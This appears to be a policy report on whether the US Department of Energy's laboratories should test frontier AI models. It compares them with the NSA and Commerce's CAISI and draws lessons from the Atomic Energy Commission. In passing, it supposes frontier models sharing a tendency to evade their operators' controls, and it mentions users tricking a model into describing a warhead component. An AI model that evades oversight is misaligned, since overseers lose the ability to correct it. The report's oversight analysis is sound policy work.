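The same month, NNSA picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River. NNSA (2026) stressed that this wasn't a final award. If the project goes ahead, a company whose models NNSA tests could become a tenant on NNSA's site.

DOE has its own reasons to want these projects to succeed. It expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), and a data centre would bring jobs and tax revenue to the area much sooner. Brookfield was still talking to possible users in July. The announcements for Paducah and Savannah River mention neither the rent nor any security conditions for the companies that will use the buildings.

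Not every site has gone ahead. DOE asked for proposals for Oak Ridge but had stopped accepting them by August, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. So DOE can turn developers away, and its leases could give it some influence over them if it included the security terms that FDD has proposed. But DOE would struggle to insist on those terms if it badly wanted the developer as a tenant.

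### How the Atomic Energy Commission lost the public's trust

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. A second act, in 1954, allowed commercial nuclear power. It required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. The AEC therefore had to protect the public without making rules so strict that the industry would stop growing.

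By the late 1960s many critics thought the AEC was too lenient. Two of them, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at Livermore, argued that if everyone in the country received the radiation dose the AEC's limits allowed, thousands more people would die of cancer each year. The AEC disputed their figures, but in 1971 it proposed much tighter limits on what power plants could release. That year a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach to a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law.

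The dispute over emergency cooling did the most damage. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, pumps have to flood the core with new water before the fuel melts. Engineers in Idaho simulated such a break in a small model in 1970 and 1971, and most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too small to prove that commercial systems would fail, but the AEC had been relying on calculations that nobody had confirmed with a large test.

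The AEC issued interim rules and began public hearings on them in January 1972. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group of critics, questioned the AEC's experts. Daniel Ford, a member of the group, testified that many staff at Oak Ridge and the Idaho reactor station held views much closer to the group's than to the AEC's official position, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019). The final rules made small but important changes to the interim ones. The hearings had a much larger effect on the AEC's credibility, which suffered because the public learned that many of its own specialists disagreed with it.

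The AEC had tried to separate its regulators from the staff who developed nuclear power. In 1961 it put the regulators under their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different location. Both groups still answered to the same five commissioners. In 1973 the commission asked Congress to separate them by law.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025) recounts that the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration, DOE's immediate predecessor, opened on 19 January 1975. The government was motivated partly by safety, but after the 1973 oil embargo it also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy.

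Splitting the AEC didn't solve the problem at once. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and kept working as they had there.

### How far the precedent applies

The AEC's history is a strong argument against letting DOE approve AI models for release, but a much weaker one against letting its laboratories test them. The AEC's laboratories found the problem with emergency cooling, and their staff were often franker than the commission. The NRC still pays DOE's laboratories for safety research, which suggests an independent regulator can use experts from a department that promotes the technology.

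DOE would be testing other organisations' products, which should make it easier to be fair, although the AEC also licensed plants that private companies designed and owned. But the AEC had helped to develop those reactors and had spent years telling the public that they were safe. DOE didn't invent chatbots, and if one company's model fails a test, Genesis can use another's. Switching models would help less if testers found a fault that all frontier models share, such as a tendency to evade their operators' controls. DOE would then have to question the main tool of its largest science programme.

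A utility couldn't run a reactor without a licence from the AEC, whereas DOE depends on the AI companies for Genesis more than they depend on DOE. A DOE official might therefore worry about losing access to a model as well as about slowing the industry.

Secrecy could also hide the kind of disagreement that the AEC's public hearings exposed. If DOE played down its experts' doubts about a model they had tested in secret, outsiders might never find out.

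### Whether leaders see a tool or a hazard

DOE's leaders mostly describe advanced AI as a tool the country must develop quickly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at a conference in Washington that private companies would drive AI and should be "free to move fast", according to GovCIO Media & Research. Gil, who runs Genesis, told an audience in April that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time", as Liu reported.

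In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Gil acknowledges that many people in AI worry about expanding these systems so quickly. He expects to win them over with results in areas such as fusion and quantum computing. But a breakthrough in fusion wouldn't reassure someone who worries that the same model could help design a virus, because it would show that the model was powerful, which is part of what worries them.

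The White House's budget request for DOE's new AI office has similar priorities, with the money meant for Genesis and supercomputers. In October 2026, DOE described its latest grants as a way to turn "the promise of Super Intelligence for science" into results. The wording is weak evidence about DOE in particular, because the whole administration had started using "super intelligence" for AI by then.

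Speeches and press releases are meant to promote a programme, so they understate DOE's concern about danger. Some laboratory staff are much more cautious. Edmon Begoli, who directs a centre for AI security research at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media & Research that "we still don't fully understand how AI models make decisions" and that people need to understand the models' weaknesses before deploying them. His centre develops tools for testing how models withstand attacks. But the staff who take the hazards seriously work for people whose main task is to make Genesis succeed, which is the same arrangement the AEC had.

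### Openness and speed

The science laboratories publish most of their work, so other scientists can check it. The weapons laboratories can't publish their most important results, so their staff are used to reviewing each other's work in secret. AI testing needs both kinds of review, because a test for loss of control would benefit from outside criticism, while a test for warhead designs has to stay secret.

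Laboratory staff sometimes criticise their own institutions in public, as Stevens and Generous and colleagues have done. But a laboratory that wants to keep working with a developer may agree to keep an embarrassing result about the developer's model confidential.

The laboratories are used to projects that last for years, whereas a large AI developer may release several models in a single year. Begoli says a security assessment can take people "months and months", although someone may need to deploy the system within a month. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and each assessment takes a team three months. Assessing all 30 models a year would take seven or eight teams working year-round. Begoli's group is building two tools, Lantern and Photon, to automate some of this work on large computers. Automation would help most with attacks that testers already know about,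 and less with new kinds of failure.

### Pay and recruitment

The top salary on the main civil service scale is just under $200,000, while the leading AI companies advertise research jobs with base salaries of more than $300,000, plus shares. The laboratories' contractors can pay more than the civil service, so the gap is widest for the few federal officials who would check the laboratories' work. A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in enough in less than an hour to hire all seven reviewers from the earlier example at $1 million each.

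The laboratories can offer some things that companies can't, such as secret data and a chance to work on national security. They also have many scientists to draw on. El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026) puts the number Gil oversees at 40,000, so a team of 100 would need only one in 400 of them. But most specialize in other fields and would have to learn how AI models fail.

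The pay gap also creates a conflict of interest. A tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. But most testers would be contractor employees, whom that law doesn't cover. DOE would need to put equally strict rules in the laboratories' contracts, including a ban on owning shares in the companies they test and a waiting period before joining one. These rules would make recruitment even harder, so DOE would probably have to pay testers more.

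### Ways to separate the testers

NNSA's semi-autonomy is the most obvious defence against these conflicts, and NNSA doesn't run Genesis. But its administrator reports to the energy secretary, and it has its own dealings with the industry. Its laboratories use OpenAI's model on Venado, it has joined a Genesis project to speed up weapons work with AI, and it may soon have a data centre as a tenant.

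The weapons laboratories' practice of challenging each other's warhead assessments would be more useful. Los Alamos and Livermore are old rivals, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. A second laboratory could catch a badly designed AI test in the same way. It would be less likely to correct a bias that both laboratories share. If scientists at both depend on the same company's model, neither laboratory has much reason to want a finding that would end their access to it.

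A separate testing office inside DOE would go further, but the AEC's experience shows that separate managers and buildings aren't enough if both sides answer to the same leaders. Congress could give the office its own budget and a director with a fixed term, whom the secretary couldn't easily dismiss. It could bar the office from taking part in Genesis or the land deals, and from accepting free computing or engineers from companies whose models it tests. It could also require the office to send its findings to Congress unedited, so that members with the right access would learn of a warning even if the secretary disagreed with it.

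These rules would do more to protect the test results than the decision about how to respond to them. In the example at the start, the testers' report would reach Congress unaltered, but the secretary could still let the Genesis teams keep using the model. To remove this conflict of interest, Congress would have to let someone outside DOE decide what happens after a bad result.

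## How the department compares with the NSA and the Commerce Department

If Congress wants an agency outside DOE to decide what happens after a model fails a test, the two obvious candidates are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's CAISI. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, now judges how well frontier models can hack. CAISI tests them for a wider range of dangers. Neither has clear legal authority to block a release, and both have their own conflicts of interest.

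### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed reports that President Trump planned to screen frontier models before their release. According to ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model had made it necessary to move beyond voluntary, developer-led oversight. The executive order Trump signed three weeks later set up screening only for hacking ability, and only for companies that agree to it.

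The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigned the main work to three departments: Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

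A developer finishing a model that writes unusually good attack code can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA director decides that it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the developer helps to choose. These might be banks or utilities that would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that allowed only two days would still comply. A developer could also refuse altogether, because the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

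The order doesn't name DOE, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate" with which the three departments must coordinate. Commerce has a firmer place because the departments must consult it through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Leaving DOE out makes sense for a general test of hacking ability, but less so for the electricity grid, where DOE has expertise. The order instead has CISA help local utilities get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered models.

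Three days later Trump gave DOE a small part in related work. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs the energy secretary, the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to help AI companies secure their data centres and most advanced technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this help could include joint testing and technical support.

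The order also came without new money. The Congressional Research Service points out that agencies have to rely on existing appropriations and that it is unclear who should provide the resources for the classified test.

The administration has sometimes gone further than its voluntary policy. According to the same analysis, which doesn't identify the legal basis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government can evidently put heavy pressure on a developer without a licensing law. Such pressure is a poor substitute for a licensing law, because a company can't know in advance what would lead officials to step in, or how to appeal.

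### The August framework and the NSA's role

A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework covers only cyber capabilities. The government hasn't published the process, so outsiders can't tell whether any DOE laboratory helps with the tests.

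The secrecy creates problems for developers too. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company may not know beforehand whether its model will count as covered, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign developers might also be unwilling to give a model to an American intelligence agency, and might hesitate to give one to a nuclear weapons laboratory. CAISI has an advantage over both in this respect.

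Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. The NSA could copy DOE's regulation on nuclear secrets, which names sensitive subjects without revealing the secrets.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computers, so a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to it as well as dangerous. If the tests showed that a model could break into a widely used email program, telling the program's maker would make millions of Americans safer, but the NSA might lose a way into foreign networks. The order puts Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes for such flaws, which should help a little, though the NSA helps to run it.

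### Independent assessors

The NSA director has a leading role in setting the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. The think tank wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when independent assessors examine a cloud service for federal use. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

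The proposal names four possible assessors:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four already work under Pentagon contracts and have secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation of American Scientists also values their financial independence, since their agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

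DOE's contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research centres too, but they would be less independent of AI companies because they rely on them for computers and for contributions to Genesis. The Pentagon's centres are a sensible choice for checking a cyber test, but they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Assessing nuclear risk without DOE would be hard because the department controls access to the secrets an assessor would need.

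### CAISI's agreements, budget and independence

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. CAISI therefore has a working relationship with most of the leading developers, and DOE would have to build some of those relationships from scratch. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't require anyone to tell the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

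CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At the $400,000 a person assumed earlier for a DOE testing team, this budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computers. NNSA's budget request for 2027 is more than 2,900 times CAISI's annual budget.

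The government hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence. The account comes from unnamed sources, but it weakens the argument that a tester in Commerce would be safer from political pressure than one in DOE.

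Commerce also promotes American technology. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a new research centre for the department whose tasks would include supporting both export promotion and export controls. Commerce would thus share some of DOE's conflict, though it doesn't run a science programme that needs the companies' models every day.

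CAISI is small, but it can partly make up for this through TRAINS, the taskforce it chairs, which gives it access to specialists and equipment at ten DOE laboratories. These specialists still work for the laboratories, so CAISI couldn't insist on having them if Genesis needed them for a month.

Borrowing expertise also works only where another agency has it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers have to examine every step an AI agent takes, because a correct result can hide a serious mistake. The government has no standard method for this. Weapons scientists have no obvious advantage in this work, so CAISI would need more AI specialists of its own.

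The companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work if the government takes part. The government can probably add most to the auditors' work by testing models for nuclear risks, because private auditors would normally lack access to Restricted Data.

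### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, doesn't give DOE an obvious role. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members, besides the force's four leaders. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and two outside participants. Neither list includes Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Hindustan Times also doesn't name DOE among the force's partner agencies, although the force will study risks involving energy infrastructure.

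At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. Nuclear weapons, DOE's main area of expertise, aren't listed separately, though they might come under dual-use applications. Gold counts the force's 120 days from the adoption of the charter, so its recommendations would be due around 12 February 2027.

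Trump's AI task force wants AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. DOE will probably have to be involved in this plan. If a user tricked a model into describing a warhead component, a warning sent only to the FBI or CISA would be of limited use until someone at DOE's NNSA had judged whether the description was right.

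### The three bodies compared

| Function | DOE | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Has three of the four fastest machines on the TOP500 list, but Solstice was still in planning in June 2026 | Relies on companies' frontier models | Has $10 million a year, far too little for a large computer |
| Testing | Has tested Claude for nuclear risk since 2024 | Helps design the classified cyber test and decides which models are covered | Had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
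| Protecting | Hosts OpenAI's o3 on a closed machine and shares the June 2026 assignment to help secure AI | Protects secret government networks and shares the same assignment | Can draw on NIST's security standards, but isn't named in the June assignment |
| Regulating | Could seek to block a release only over nuclear secrets, through the courts | Can designate a model but can't require a licence | Depends on voluntary agreements, though several bills would create a regulator in Commerce |
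| Verifying | Has decades of work on seals, sensors and information barriers | Could use intelligence to look for hidden data centres | Has testing methods to share with other countries, but no record of arms inspections |

DOE's clearest advantage is in verifying agreements, but no agreement on AI yet needs verifying. In testing, DOE leads on nuclear weapons, the NSA on hacking, and the Commerce Department's CAISI on dealing with developers and covering several risks at once. None of them has general power to regulate, so naming one the lead agency would change little when a company refuses to cooperate.

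### DOE as the lead agency

The president could issue a new executive order putting DOE in charge of voluntary testing. Compulsory testing would require an act of Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains most of what that act would need, but Congress would have to add a larger fine and a clear power to stop a release.

The cost would be modest by DOE's standards. The 100-person team assumed earlier would cost $40 million a year, and renting 1,000 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each would add $17.5 million, although computers in a classified building would cost more. The total of about $58 million is nearly six times CAISI's budget but less than the roughly $80 million that Britain spends.

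Staffing would be harder, because DOE would need specialists in AI agents and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. It would also need a few federal officials who are independent of Genesis and able to overrule both the laboratories and the companies.

Few people without ties to DOE support having its national laboratories lead on frontier AI security. Hawley and Blumenthal come closest, but they leave open who should be the permanent regulator. Even Poneman wants the White House to direct policy.

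### A testing service for another agency

DOE wouldn't need a new law to test models on behalf of CAISI or the NSA, since other agencies already use the laboratories. But any party can end such an arrangement. The ATOMIC Act would give the nuclear part of this testing a legal basis, and it could usefully require NNSA to share its findings with the lead agency by a fixed date.

CAISI couldn't pay for much of this from its present budget. Twenty full-time laboratory specialists would cost $8 million a year, leaving CAISI $2 million for everything else. Congress would have to give CAISI more money or pay the laboratories directly. With direct payment, the tests could continue if CAISI lost its funding, but DOE would keep control of the specialists' time.

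The lead agency would need its own cleared staff who could read a classified report and question it. Five people might be enough at first. Without them, CAISI would have to accept NNSA's conclusions on trust, and DOE would in effect decide whether a model was dangerous.

This arrangement is close to how TRAINS works now. It fits Turk's view of the laboratories as a resource for every agency, Stevens's doubts about DOE as a regulator, and the two plans from Representatives Jacobs and Maloy. The Federation of American Scientists prefers help from the Pentagon or a new Commerce laboratory, and either could compete with DOE for everything except nuclear testing.

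### A secure host for companies' models

A laboratory could also keep a copy of a company's model on a closed machine and let several agencies test it there. Los Alamos and OpenAI did something similar under an ordinary agreement. An agreement for regular testing should cover how soon each new version arrives, who may use it, and when the laboratory must delete it. Congress might add penalties for leaking a company's trade secrets, which would make other developers more willing to take part.

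Hosting a model takes relatively little computing. A model with a few trillion 8-bit weights fits on about 24 of Lux's GPUs, so 1,000 similar chips could run about 40 copies at once. The main requirements are a secure building with spare power and perhaps a dozen cleared engineers. Given NNSA's record of construction delays, a laboratory that already has such a building could start much sooner than one that had to build it.

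The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details of models held in federal systems could attract attackers, and a machine with weights from five developers would be a better target than five separate machines with one developer's weights each. The laboratory could reduce the risk by deleting each model after testing. The NSA has its own classified computers, so a DOE host would be most useful to CAISI and to NNSA's own testers.

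OpenAI has accepted this arrangement for research, and the June memorandum gives the energy secretary a reason to offer it to other developers. But some may prefer to keep their models in a cloud service they control, as OpenAI did for the Pentagon.

### A body for checking agreements

NNSA could begin research on verifying AI agreements under its existing programmes for arms control and for detecting weapons work. A few million dollars a year would pay for a small team to install seals and power sensors on real servers, test them, and try to defeat the seals and sensors. NNSA would probably have to borrow chip security experts.

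Before actual inspections could begin, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a limit, and Congress would have to let foreign inspectors examine privately owned chips. If the agreement were a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it. If all 100 voted, the Democrats' expected 56 seats would leave them 11 votes short.

Generous and colleagues favour exploring AI treaties, and Baker and colleagues want more research on verification, though not specifically from DOE. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website presents the laboratories' AI work as White House science policy, through the Genesis Mission. Because the president opposes international regulation of AI, NNSA is unlikely to receive a large budget for inspections soon. It could still practise inspections at American data centres whose owners agreed to take part.
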